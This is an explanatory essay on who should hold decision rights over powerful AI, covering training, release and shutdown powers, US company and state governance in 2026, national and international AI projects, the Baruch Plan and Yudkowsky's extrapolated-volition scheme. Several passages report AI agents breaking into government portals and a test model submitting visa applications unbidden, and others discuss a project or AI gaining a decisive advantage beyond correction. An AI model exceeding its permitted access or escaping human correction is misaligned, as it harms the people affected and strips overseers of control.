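# Decision rights over powerful AI: one system, many systems or shared ownership

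## What there is to decide, and who decides now

Decision rights over powerful AI are the recognised powers to settle whether a developer trains an AI system, what values the system has, who may use it and when it stops. Who should hold these rights has become a pressing question because several companies are now trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people can do. Whoever directs such a system could gain a large share of the world's income and much of its military strength, and a bad mistake could hurt people far outside the company or country responsible.

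Proposals fall into three families. Under a single authority, one public body directs the only frontier project, where "frontier" means the most capable systems of the day. With many competing systems, several independent holders each direct their own. In an ownership-weighted pool, states or investors share a project or a company, and their votes depend on how much they paid in or own. In practice, "control of AI" involves at least seven decisions, and different parties can make different ones. People who argue for one of these proposals often speak of control as a single thing that somebody either has or lacks.

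### Seven decisions

- Training: whether to begin a large training run, how much computing power to spend on it, and whether to break it off.
- Values: which goals, rules and refusals the developer trains into the model.
- Release: whether the model leaves the laboratory, and in what form. A company can sell answers from its own servers, or it can publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which anyone can then copy.
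- Access: which customers and countries may use the model, at what price and on what terms.
- Military use: whether armed forces and intelligence agencies may use it, and for which tasks.
- Shutdown: who can stop a running system or withdraw it from service.
- Proceeds: how owners, workers, taxpayers and other countries share the money.

Power over one of these decisions gives little control over the next. A regulator who could veto releases would have no say over a model still in testing, and models in testing have already caused problems. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first case before the White House's AI task force in October 2026 was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Companies also treat training and release as separate choices. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*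 (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September 2026, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that pacing progress sometimes means not training a model at all.

### Proposing, owning and knowing

Economists who study firms have long had to take authority apart in this way, and three of their distinctions carry over to AI.

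In *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen divided every decision into four steps: proposing a course of action, ratifying it, carrying it out, and monitoring the result and giving out rewards or penalties. They called proposing and carrying out "decision management", and ratifying and monitoring "decision control". They argued that when managers do not bear most of the financial consequences of their choices, the organisations that survive tend to give management and control to different people, because managers could otherwise spend other people's money as they liked. A company's board of directors is the standard example of a separate controller.

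When a company releases a new model, a research team tests it and proposes a launch, the chief executive or the board ratifies the launch, engineers put the model on the servers, and a safety team watches for faults and misuse. All four steps happen inside the company. Fama and Jensen had investors' losses in mind, and if those were the only losses at stake, a competent board might provide enough separation between these roles. But a release that goes badly wrong also harms people who own no shares. Fama and Jensen did not extend their reasoning to those people, but if we do, it implies that someone outside the company should ratify or monitor the release.

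In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart start from the fact that a contract can list some rights over an asset but never all of them. They define ownership of the asset as residual control, the right to decide whatever no law, contract or charter has already settled.

Suppose a defence ministry licenses a model to translate and sort intelligence, then during a war wants to use it for something the contract doesn't mention, such as ranking targets. The ministry needs the company's permission if the company owns the weights and runs the model on its own servers. But if the ministry owns a copy outright, it can go ahead, and the company can only decide whether to help.

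Ownership therefore determines what each side can do if talks fail, and so what each side gets if they succeed. In an invented example, cooperation on the new use is worth 100 in total. If the company has residual control, it can walk away and earn 40 from other customers while the ministry gets nothing. They split the remaining 60 equally, so the company ends with 70 and the ministry with 30. If the ministry has residual control, it could get 50 out of the model with its own engineers, while the company alone would get nothing. They split the other 50, so the ministry ends with 75 and the company with 25. The side without ownership expects to keep less of whatever its own effort adds, so it invests less beforehand. Grossman and Hart weigh that loss against the stronger incentive that ownership gives the other side. Their model includes only the two bargaining parties, which leaves out the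 people on the target list, but it does explain why a company and a ministry would fight over who holds the weights.

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. The two can differ because the person with the right to decide may lack the information to use it well. In the paper's model, a boss with formal authority and her subordinate each study a set of possible projects. Some projects are disastrous, so a boss who has learned nothing does better to take advice than to pick blindly. Let *E* be the probability that the boss learns which project suits her best, and *e* the probability that the subordinate learns which suits him. With probability *E*, the boss chooses for herself. With probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, only the subordinate is informed,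 and she approves his recommendation if their interests are close enough for his advice to beat doing nothing.

With *E* at 0.1 and *e* at 0.9, the subordinate makes the decision 81% of the time, although he has no right to decide. Closer supervision raises *E*, but it also makes him search less hard, because his expected reward for finding a good project is proportional to 1 − *E*.

For AI, this problem arises with shutdown. OpenAI had every right to stop its own agents (models that act on computers by themselves) when they got into websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission in mid-2026, but it did not notice the intrusions. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) recounts that researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found them. Governments have even less access to the facts. President Trump told reporters in September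 that outsiders have a very hard time getting into these models because they are so complex (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In Aghion and Tirole's terms, he was describing a government with a very small *E*. Such a government could pass a law giving itself the final decision on every release and still end up approving whatever the companies recommend.

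### Counting systems and counting deciders

How many frontier AI systems there are and how many parties decide about them are separate questions, though debates about AI governance often conflate them. The answer to each can be one or several, which gives four combinations. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats the questions separately. He proposes that companies with shares open to investors and states worldwide should build AGI, and he describes one version with a single company and another with several.

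| | One decider | Many deciders |
|---|---|---|
| One frontier system | A national project that one government owns and runs, on the pattern of the wartime Manhattan Project | A single company whose voting shares belong to investors and states in many countries, as in Bostrom's one-company version |
| Many frontier systems | Several companies, none of which may train or release a model without the approval of the same regulator | The United States in late 2026, where rival companies each answer to their own board |

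People tend to forget the lower left cell, which has one decider and several systems. Somebody who worries that rival developers will race each other into an accident has a reason to want one decider, but that alone is no reason to want one system. A licensing body with real powers could hold back every developer at once and still leave several systems in existence, in case one had a hidden flaw.

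The number of deciders also affects how much control a given decision right provides. A company with no rivals can keep a harmful product off the market by declining to build it, but Bostrom points out that when there are several companies, another may build it instead. He takes this as an argument for having one lead developer, or very few, if it is important that the developer as well as the government shapes how AGI affects the world.

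A company can also have many owners but few people who make the decisions. Bostrom imagines three classes of shares that all receive profits but carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If a company issued a billion one-vote shares and a million 1,000-vote shares, each class would have a billion votes, so the holders of about one share in a thousand would have half the votes. Such a company could have owners in every country and still belong in the left-hand column.

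Two more terms are needed, because none of these tools tells anyone who ought to decide.

Legitimacy is the right to decide, as distinct from the power to decide. OpenAI has the power to train its next model because it has the chips and the staff, but that doesn't settle whether it has the right to take the risk on other people's behalf.

A decision-maker is accountable when others can demand its reasons, judge them and impose a penalty. A company that publishes safety reports is open about its conduct, but it is not accountable for that conduct if nobody can question the reports or act on them.

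### The companies

In the United States, where most leading developers are based, company executives and boards hold nearly all of the seven rights. The table shows who held each right at the start of December 2026.

| Decision | Who settles it | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Executives and boards | States can require a published safety framework; no federal licence exists |
| Values | The developer, which writes its own document on how its models should behave | Users and critics can complain; no public body has to approve the document |
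| Release | Executives and boards | Federal security agencies can look early if the company agrees |
| Access | The developer, through prices and terms of use | Governments can restrict sales on their own territory |
| Military use | The company and the defence department, by contract | Congress can legislate |
| Shutdown | The developer, for models on its own servers; nobody, once the weights are public | Courts can order a company to stop |
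| Proceeds | Boards and shareholders | Governments can tax |

The companies hold this position mostly through residual control, meaning that the owner decides whatever the law leaves open. OpenAI and Google decide what values their widely used models should have because they own the models and no federal law settles the matter. No statute gave them that right. Their position is therefore less secure than it looks, since a legislature can regulate any residual right. Even Bostrom, who wants governments to promise not to seize AI companies, assumes that the host government can block the development or sale of a product it considers unsafe.

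Boards differ in how far they can check the executives. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also chairs the board and holds a majority of the votes through a special class of shares, so he comes close to ratifying his own decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, a legal form in which the charter names a public mission and directors have more room to put that mission ahead of profit. This form does not give anyone outside the company a part in the decision.

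### The states

Three state laws place duties on frontier developers. One is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their frameworks for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. It also protects employee whistleblowers. The law's effect depends largely on how officials apply it. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), argues that California's choices will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

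New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect the same day. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, though the audits don't start until 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

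All of these duties count as monitoring in Fama and Jensen's scheme. They give officials information, which raises the *E* of governments that have had little of it. But a developer that publishes its framework and reports on time can train or release a model without anyone's permission. The states' authority is also uncertain. Duball notes that Congress has tried to override state AI rules before and could try again.

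### The White House

Federal policy relies on voluntary cooperation from AI companies. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained a set of voluntary commitments from them, including outside testing of new models. The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Congress has not passed a general law on these issues. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets developers show their most cyber-capable models to national security agencies during a 30-day window. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) describes the scheme as voluntary, with no government authority to approve or block a launch.

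The latest promise is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Trump and six executives signed on 29 September 2026. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Each company promises to put internal controls on its models, assign a team to prevent unintended intrusions, hire an independent external auditor, and have a committee of its board review the auditor's reports. The text says Congress might one day write these steps into law. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, called the commitment a statement of principles and that Trump called it "morally binding".

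Little authority moved that day, judged by Fama and Jensen's four steps. Zuckerberg suggested the accord to Trump at a state dinner and then drafted it, according to press reports collected in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), so one of the companies it covers proposed the rules. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. The power to ratify a training run or a release did not move. Monitoring gets stronger, but the company picks the auditor and its own directors read the result. Görgen objects in an opinion piece that no public authority receives the reports or can impose a sanction, and he appears to be right about the audits.

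The government has since asked companies for more reporting of incidents. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force* that on 4 October Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission at the head of a "Super Intelligence Force". The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for working out how the government should handle the technology. One of its vice chairs, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system through which laboratories give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). Stan writes that the task force's leaders told companies they would not tolerate late notification, but that no new laws or rules were discussed at the first meeting.

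The September text set no deadlines, but the task force and the six companies agreed on some in early December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to have a safety team, an external auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

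It is hard to say before the first deadline has passed whether a moral obligation will hold against commercial pressure. Trump argued that the companies have too much to lose and will police each other. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that he doubted self-policing deserved so much faith. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center called for legal liability and regulation, arguing that the American people bear the consequences. The promises may have a little more legal force than their wording suggests. US law forbids deceptive business practices, so a company that announced an audit and never commissioned one might have to answer to the Federal Trade Commission, though nobody has tested that with these promises. Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning a private standards body since July,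 which would be a rival source of rules. One of its tasks would be to define how companies report incidents.

### Everyone else

Other governments can regulate what companies sell on their territory. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, the European Commission can require a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model from the EU market. But these governments have no comparable say over what an American company trains or how it tests its models. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), a diplomatic statement of 10 November 2026, holds that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, but it gives no one any new rights.

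In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. Australia had full formal authority over its own health system, but OpenAI had the information about the break-in. By Görgen's account, the company learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox.

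## One system under a public authority

The argument for putting one body in charge of all frontier AI resembles one in *Leviathan* (1651), where the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes asked how people would live if nobody had authority over anyone else. He thought people were equal enough that even the weakest could kill the strongest, by trickery or with help from others. Everyone would therefore have reason to fear everyone else, and a sensible person who expected an attack might strike first. Promises of peace would do little good, because whoever kept their promise first couldn't be sure the others would keep theirs. Hobbes concluded that people should all agree to obey a sovereign strong enough to punish anyone who broke the agreement.

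Hobbes thought the sovereign could be an assembly or one person, though he preferred a monarch. He opposed dividing the sovereign's powers because if one body commanded the army and another controlled the taxes that paid for it, they would eventually disagree, and no higher authority could settle the dispute. He blamed the English Civil War on the belief that the king, the Lords and the Commons shared these powers.

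Hobbes did not extend the argument to a world government. He saw that kings were always ready for war with each other, but he thought this less miserable than a war of all individuals because the kings' subjects could still work and trade. Anyone who uses Hobbes to defend a single authority over AI has to explain why that exception no longer holds. They would probably answer that borders would give people little protection if several states or companies each had a system that could design a pathogen or disable a rival's defences.

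A world ruled by a single sovereign of the kind Hobbes recommended would be a "singleton", which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major matters such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic whose citizens pursued their own goals, or a friendly superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) that nobody could stop.

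Bostrom is attracted to the idea of a singleton because any singleton could solve coordination problems that independent powers may be unable to solve, such as stopping an arms race that none of them wants. He also argues that a state or small group that gets far ahead in superintelligence might form a singleton on its own terms, when one set up beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly. He thinks a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and that one will more likely than not form eventually. If he is right, even people who dislike the idea have a stake in which kind forms.

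### How a project could become a government

A body that directs the only frontier AI project may have no say over taxes, borders or schools. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a Forethought research note by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes how such a body could still become a world government. MacAskill and Hadshar assume that developers can solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system do what its developers intend.

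The first project to build AGI has to decide what the AGI will obey. It can write a constitution, but somebody must interpret unclear passages and amend the text, and the obvious candidate is the project's governing board. If the board takes this role, it has residual control over the AGI and every system the AGI helps to build.

Next, suppose the AGI soon leads to superintelligence through a large intelligence explosion. The project might then be able to automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from building a superintelligence. MacAskill and Hadshar admit that this is speculative. If it happened, the project would have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, and would be governing the world even if its founders had not intended that. It could still give power back,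 for example by publishing the model's weights, but nobody could force it to.

The argument depends on how fast AI improves, how long the fast period lasts, and how far the project can manage without outsiders. To see why the first two matter, suppose a rival is six months behind, and each project's progress speeds up tenfold once its AI can do AI research. If the fast period lasts six months or more, the leader will be five years ahead, measured in ordinary progress, when the rival's own fast period begins. If it lasts only two months, the leader will be two years ahead at that point, but two months later the rival will be only six months behind again. The leader would have well under a year to make its temporary advantage permanent.

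The third condition concerns suppliers. A project that needs new chips from factories abroad has to keep the countries that own those factories content, but one that can improve its AI through better software alone does not. MacAskill and Hadshar say that nobody yet knows how fast, sustained or concentrated an intelligence explosion would be, and claim only that we cannot rule out extremes of all three.

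A private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government starts with far more force and can monitor the company or take it over. No one else in the country can do that to a government's project, but foreign states could threaten war or withhold chip-making parts until they got a copy of the weights. Those threats would work less well against a coalition of governments that had more military power and contained the whole chip supply chain.

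MacAskill and Hadshar nonetheless think the prospect of world government counts in favour of a project run by a coalition, because they worry more about autocracy than about world government as such. An AGI built by a company might obey the chief executive. If it obeyed the board, the chief executive might still outwit the directors, and even a faithful board would answer to shareholders, who make up a small fraction of society. Democratic governments at least have practice in controlling political power. If one government in the coalition turned authoritarian, the others could resist. MacAskill and Hadshar would limit membership to democracies and fix the members' voting weights in advance. They hold these conclusions weakly and do not claim that such a project is the best choice when other considerations are included.

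They also want the arrangement to be interim, because people will design a better world government after more thought and with AI's help. The members would sign a binding agreement to renegotiate after a set number of years, as the founders of the satellite consortium Intelsat did. This is sensible if the agreement can bind the members, but no court or army could force a project with a decisive strategic advantage to comply. The expiry date would hold only if the members could enforce it against one another from inside the project, or if they had trained the AI to stop taking the board's orders on that date.

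Countries outside the project have reason to fear it, and they might respond by stealing the weights, cutting corners on safety to catch up, or bombing the data centres. MacAskill and Hadshar would therefore offer them large benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty.

### A national project

The best-known plan for a single authority would put just one government in charge. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected an arrangement looser than outright nationalisation, in which the leading laboratories would agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge their efforts. Congress would pay for chips and power, and the companies would work for the defence department somewhat as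 Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site.

He thinks that companies cannot protect their weights from Chinese intelligence without the government's help, and that competing companies will not slow down when a safety test gives a worrying result, whereas a single project with a clear lead could use some of that lead to work on safety. He also argues that the United States already has a military that could seize power, and that courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained it. He writes that the special governance structures of AI companies, by contrast, collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He presumably means OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, only for him to return within days.

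After launch, decisions in this version would go up a chain of command that Aschenbrenner compares to the one for nuclear weapons, which ends with the president. He would have the Senate confirm the project's key officials, partly because Congress knew so little about the Manhattan Project. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes dividing up the decisions further, though she takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea. Under her proposal, Congress would create a board of technical experts with binding authority to approve or refuse the training of new models and any expansion of a model's permissions. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. In Fama and Jensen's terms, the project's managers would propose decisions and the board would ratify them, a separation that AI companies lack today.

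Hastings-Woodhouse also describes a legal route that does not require buying companies. The Defense Production Act lets the president compel firms to accept defence contracts and control the distribution of essential materials. A president who directed all the best chips to one project would in effect forbid frontier training anywhere else. She notes that experts disagree about whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts.

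Calls for public ownership multiplied in 2026. In May, the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett argued for nationalising parts of the AI industry. *Who should own AI?* (Khanna, 2026), a reply in The Straits Times, summarises their reasons. Advanced AI could help someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen, so states should control it as they control nuclear technology. A few firms are also gaining economic power that can turn into political power. Finally, the public paid for much of the underlying research and produced the training data, so it deserves a share of the returns. These reasons support different decision rights. The danger of misuse supports public control over training and release, while the public's contribution supports a share of the proceeds, which a tax could provide.

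In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (October 2026) wrote that outsiders cannot tell whether the companies are building something that could kill everyone or exaggerating to attract investors. He objects to a bill drafted by Anthropic because, by his account, regulators would block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

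Some of the year's other proposals are called nationalisation but would leave companies building rival systems rather than create a single authority. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of each large AI company, and Trump administration officials have held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profit-sharing. Adam Thierer lists both in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where he calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes "soft".

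Thierer rejects them all. He argues that societies find out which ideas work through competition, and that officials who owned AI companies would have to choose which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. He would deal with the risks through general taxes and regulations. Khanna adds that bureaucracies reward caution more than experiment, so nationalised laboratories would probably produce slower and less capable AI. He also doubts the nuclear comparison, because inspectors can guard uranium but nobody can restrict access to code that people have already downloaded onto millions of laptops.

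Defenders of a national project can accept much of this. Khanna himself says the case for state control is strongest for frontier models and weakest for the thousands of firms that build products on them. Aschenbrenner would leave civilian uses to private companies after the initial danger had passed, much as Boeing built bombers for the air force and then used the technology in its 707 airliner. Khanna also allows that state laboratories might be safer, and anyone who mainly fears an accident would gladly accept slower progress in return. Slowness is a harder objection for Aschenbrenner to answer, because he wants the project to beat China as well as to be careful.

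The two sides of the debate over whether anyone can restrict access to AI are partly talking about different models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in making AI chips can each be done by only one to three companies in the world, whereas each export-controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He estimates that the largest training run possible in 2030 would need tens of millions of top-end chips and as much electricity as a city of a million people, which would be hard to hide. So a government might be able to control who trains the next models, even though it could not recall those already on people's laptops. Belfield warns that his case weakens if better algorithms reduce the need for chips, or if developers learn to spread training over many small sites.

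Aschenbrenner says his main claim is a prediction, and two essays on the Effective Altruism Forum dispute it. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* observes that armies depend on electricity, steel and computing, yet the US government never took over those industries and remains an ordinary customer. Aschenbrenner would have to answer that a company with a superintelligence, unlike a power company, could perhaps overthrow the government that buys from it. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that presenting AI as a contest between nations makes the dangerous race he describes more likely. That is plausible, though Aschenbrenner expects China to start a large AGI effort whatever Americans write about it. By December 2026 Washington had obtained voluntary pledges from the companies and no mergers had taken place, but his deadline has not yet passed.

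### An international monopoly

Many governments could also own a single project together. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, which would begin with a pilot, take in the remaining frontier projects, and only then seek agreements with adversaries. He argues that this could be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse than a project led by a technology company or a single state. After launch, a board of member governments would make the decisions. The members would have to settle how to divide the votes and whether one powerful member can block the rest.

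In 1946, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up under certain conditions. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) chose this episode as a guide to AI in *International Control of Powerful Technology* because it is a rare case in which influential people in a state with a technological monopoly seriously considered giving it up.

The first full plan was the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946). Historians call it the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after the committee's chairmen, but the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and a few other consultants did most of the work. They concluded that inspection alone would fail. The Spectator (1946) explained that inspectors "would not always know what to look for".

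Under the plan, a United Nations body called the Atomic Development Authority would therefore have owned and run the industry. It would have taken over every uranium mine, refinery and plant producing material for bombs, including the American plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford. It would have run its own reactors and done its own research on atomic weapons, so that it always knew at least as much as any government. Countries could have run civilian power stations under licence, using fuel the authority had treated to make it useless in bombs. A rough equivalent for AI would be an international body that owned all the advanced chips, trained the only frontier models, and supplied countries with weaker models it considered safe.

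The consultants also planned for the authority's collapse. They wanted its plants spread among countries in a strategic balance, so that if each government then seized the plants on its soil, no country would come out far ahead. But they relied on a treatment for the fuel that turned out not to work, and they left open whether the authority would destroy the existing bombs or keep them.

President Truman sent the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan at the UN, and Baruch altered it. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, he proposed that the authority own or manage all activities "potentially dangerous" to world security. He left mining and refining to private industry. The earlier report had relied on openness and cooperation, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's history of the plan. Baruch demanded "immediate, swift and sure punishment"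 for violators, words that the Australian foreign minister relayed to his government in the cable *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*. He also insisted that there be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", so that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape punishment.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied on 19 June with a proposal that all countries ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violations under its own law, and the veto would stay. American officials found this unacceptable because only the United States had atomic bombs, and it would have had to destroy them before anyone knew whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

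The veto dominated the debate that followed, though several Americans, including Dean Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann, thought it hardly mattered. They argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could stop it only by going to war, and no voting rule at the United Nations would change that. The authority would have had mines, laboratories and reactors but no armed force. Zaidi and Dafoe add that Baruch had stressed the veto so heavily in public that he left himself little room to compromise.

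The order of the steps was a more serious obstacle. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium and facilities, while the United States kept its bombs and went on making more until late in the process. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. An inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown the US Air Force where to bomb. The Soviet Union had reason to fear such an attack. Several American generals favoured a preventive strike, and in 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that the Soviet Union accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed.

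In December 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American approach by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The delegates took the abstentions as an effective veto, and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and by 1959 the world had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that more skilful diplomacy would have saved the plan. Stalin was committed to building a bomb, and the documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister did not necessarily think an agreement possible or desirable. Many American officials were not very keen either. They believed the Soviet Union was too backward to catch up soon, which gave them little reason to share. One US war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last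 until 1956, although two government science advisers had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet test came about a year later than that, but about seven years earlier than the war plan assumed.

Zaidi and Dafoe also draw some encouragement from the story, because after a frightening enough shock, a proposal that would normally seem naive became the official policy of the strongest country in the world. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from a single case and list many ways AI differs. Private companies build it, its progress is harder to verify from outside, and its dangers are less visible than the ruins of Hiroshima. A country that can survive a nuclear attack and strike back gains little from more bombs, but there may be no point at which more capable AI stops being useful. However, they also judged in 2021 that the great powers'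 interests clashed less than in 1946.

Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a monopoly. History supports this, since the International Atomic Energy Agency took up partial measures from 1957, while the Atomic Development Authority was never created. But those measures did not prevent the arms race that the authority's designers had wanted to avoid, so governments' willingness to accept partial control doesn't show that it is enough.

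Belfield's allied project would avoid the obstacle of 1946 by starting without China's consent. China would then be in roughly the position the Soviet Union was in, asked to accept an arrangement while other countries held a system they had already built. MacAskill and Hadshar want to offer outsiders benefits and assurances, but these would have to overcome the same distrust.

### A procedure chosen once

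In both of these versions, officials make the decisions after launch. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on the dangers of superintelligence, proposed an alternative in which nobody does. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he assumes that one project has built a superintelligence that will reliably pursue whatever goal its programmers give it, and asks what that goal should be. He thought giving it a list of moral principles would be a mistake, because the programmers would leave out most of what people care about and later generations might be stuck with their errors.

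Yudkowsky's answer is to have the AI work out what humanity would want. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. A helpful friend who knew where it was would see that in one sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky would extend this reasoning to everything people might change their minds about. The AI would estimate what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had "grown up farther together". It would act where those wishes agree.

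Unlike in a majority vote, a strong, settled preference in 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one in 60%. It should also take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky had second thoughts about building in even these rules, because they might make it too hard for people to agree on better ones later.

Yudkowsky meant to fix only the starting procedure, though people sometimes describe the scheme as fixing an AI's values for good. The system would rewrite its procedure, replace itself with a legislature or shut down if that were humanity's extrapolated wish. He rejected granting each person's wishes individually for the same reason. A collective procedure could later hand decisions to individuals, but a system of separate wishes could not revise its own rules for how those wishes interact.

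After launch, the decider would be an idealised humanity that exists only in the AI's calculations. The programmers would have most of their influence before launch. Yudkowsky says they deserve no larger vote than anyone else, and admits that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". A young system that found human wishes too chaotic to extrapolate would suspend itself or call a programmer. He also considers a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He is unsure about this, because an American from 1800 might well have vetoed the America of 2000, including its marriages between black and white people.

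The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* names two main problems with the proposal: nobody knows how to build such a system, and people's values might not converge even after ideal reflection. There is also a political problem. If the AI announces that humanity would want something and most living people object, it can treat their objection as a sign that they don't yet know enough. Yudkowsky recognizes that this reasoning is dangerous between humans, and writes that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's real wishes while Fred protests. He thinks the AI's case is different because it could extrapolate far more reliably than a politician and would not share the human urge to interfere. Someone would have to verify both claims before launch, since afterwards people could no longer correct the system simply by disagreeing with it.

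### Kant's objection

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant agreed with Hobbes that states without a common authority are in a condition of war, even when nobody is fighting. Yet he preferred a peaceful federation of separate states to a single power that had absorbed the others. He expected laws to lose their force as a government's territory grew, so that a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy. In the same essay he said that reason favours a world republic, but he settled for a federation because states would refuse to join such a republic. His objection to universal monarchy therefore applies most strongly to a national AI project that wins a race and then rules everyone else, and less to a union that countries enter by consent.

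Defenders of a singleton can answer the point about size with Bostrom's argument that we should not assume a singleton would be as rigid and meddlesome as a large human bureaucracy. A superintelligence might enforce a few background conditions, such as a ban on certain weapons, and otherwise interfere so little that people hardly noticed it. It could also protect a variety of societies within its borders.

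But if AI lets one government administer the whole world well, it removes the weakness that Kant expected to bring a world despotism down. Bostrom himself thinks a singleton with good enough surveillance and security technology might be stable forever. A badly run state today can fall behind its neighbours, its people can leave, and reformers can point to better-run states. A singleton would have no neighbours, so any protection against bad rule would have to come from inside, through devices such as an expiry date, a board that can refuse a training run, or a requirement that several governments agree before the AI acts. Hobbes would have objected that a government limited in this way might be unable to act in an emergency. That risk is real, and how much of it to accept depends on whether a paralysed authority or a tyrannical one is the greater danger.

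## Many competing systems

A singleton has no outside rivals to restrain it, and people who favour many competing systems want such rivals to exist. Some mainly fear tyranny, while others doubt that any one body could know enough about people's needs, or share enough of their values, to direct AI for everyone.

"Many competing systems" can mean three different things:

- Rival companies each direct a frontier system, as in the United States today.
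- Rival states each direct a national project, or control the companies on their own territory.
- Every person has AI that takes instructions from them, perhaps running on their own devices.

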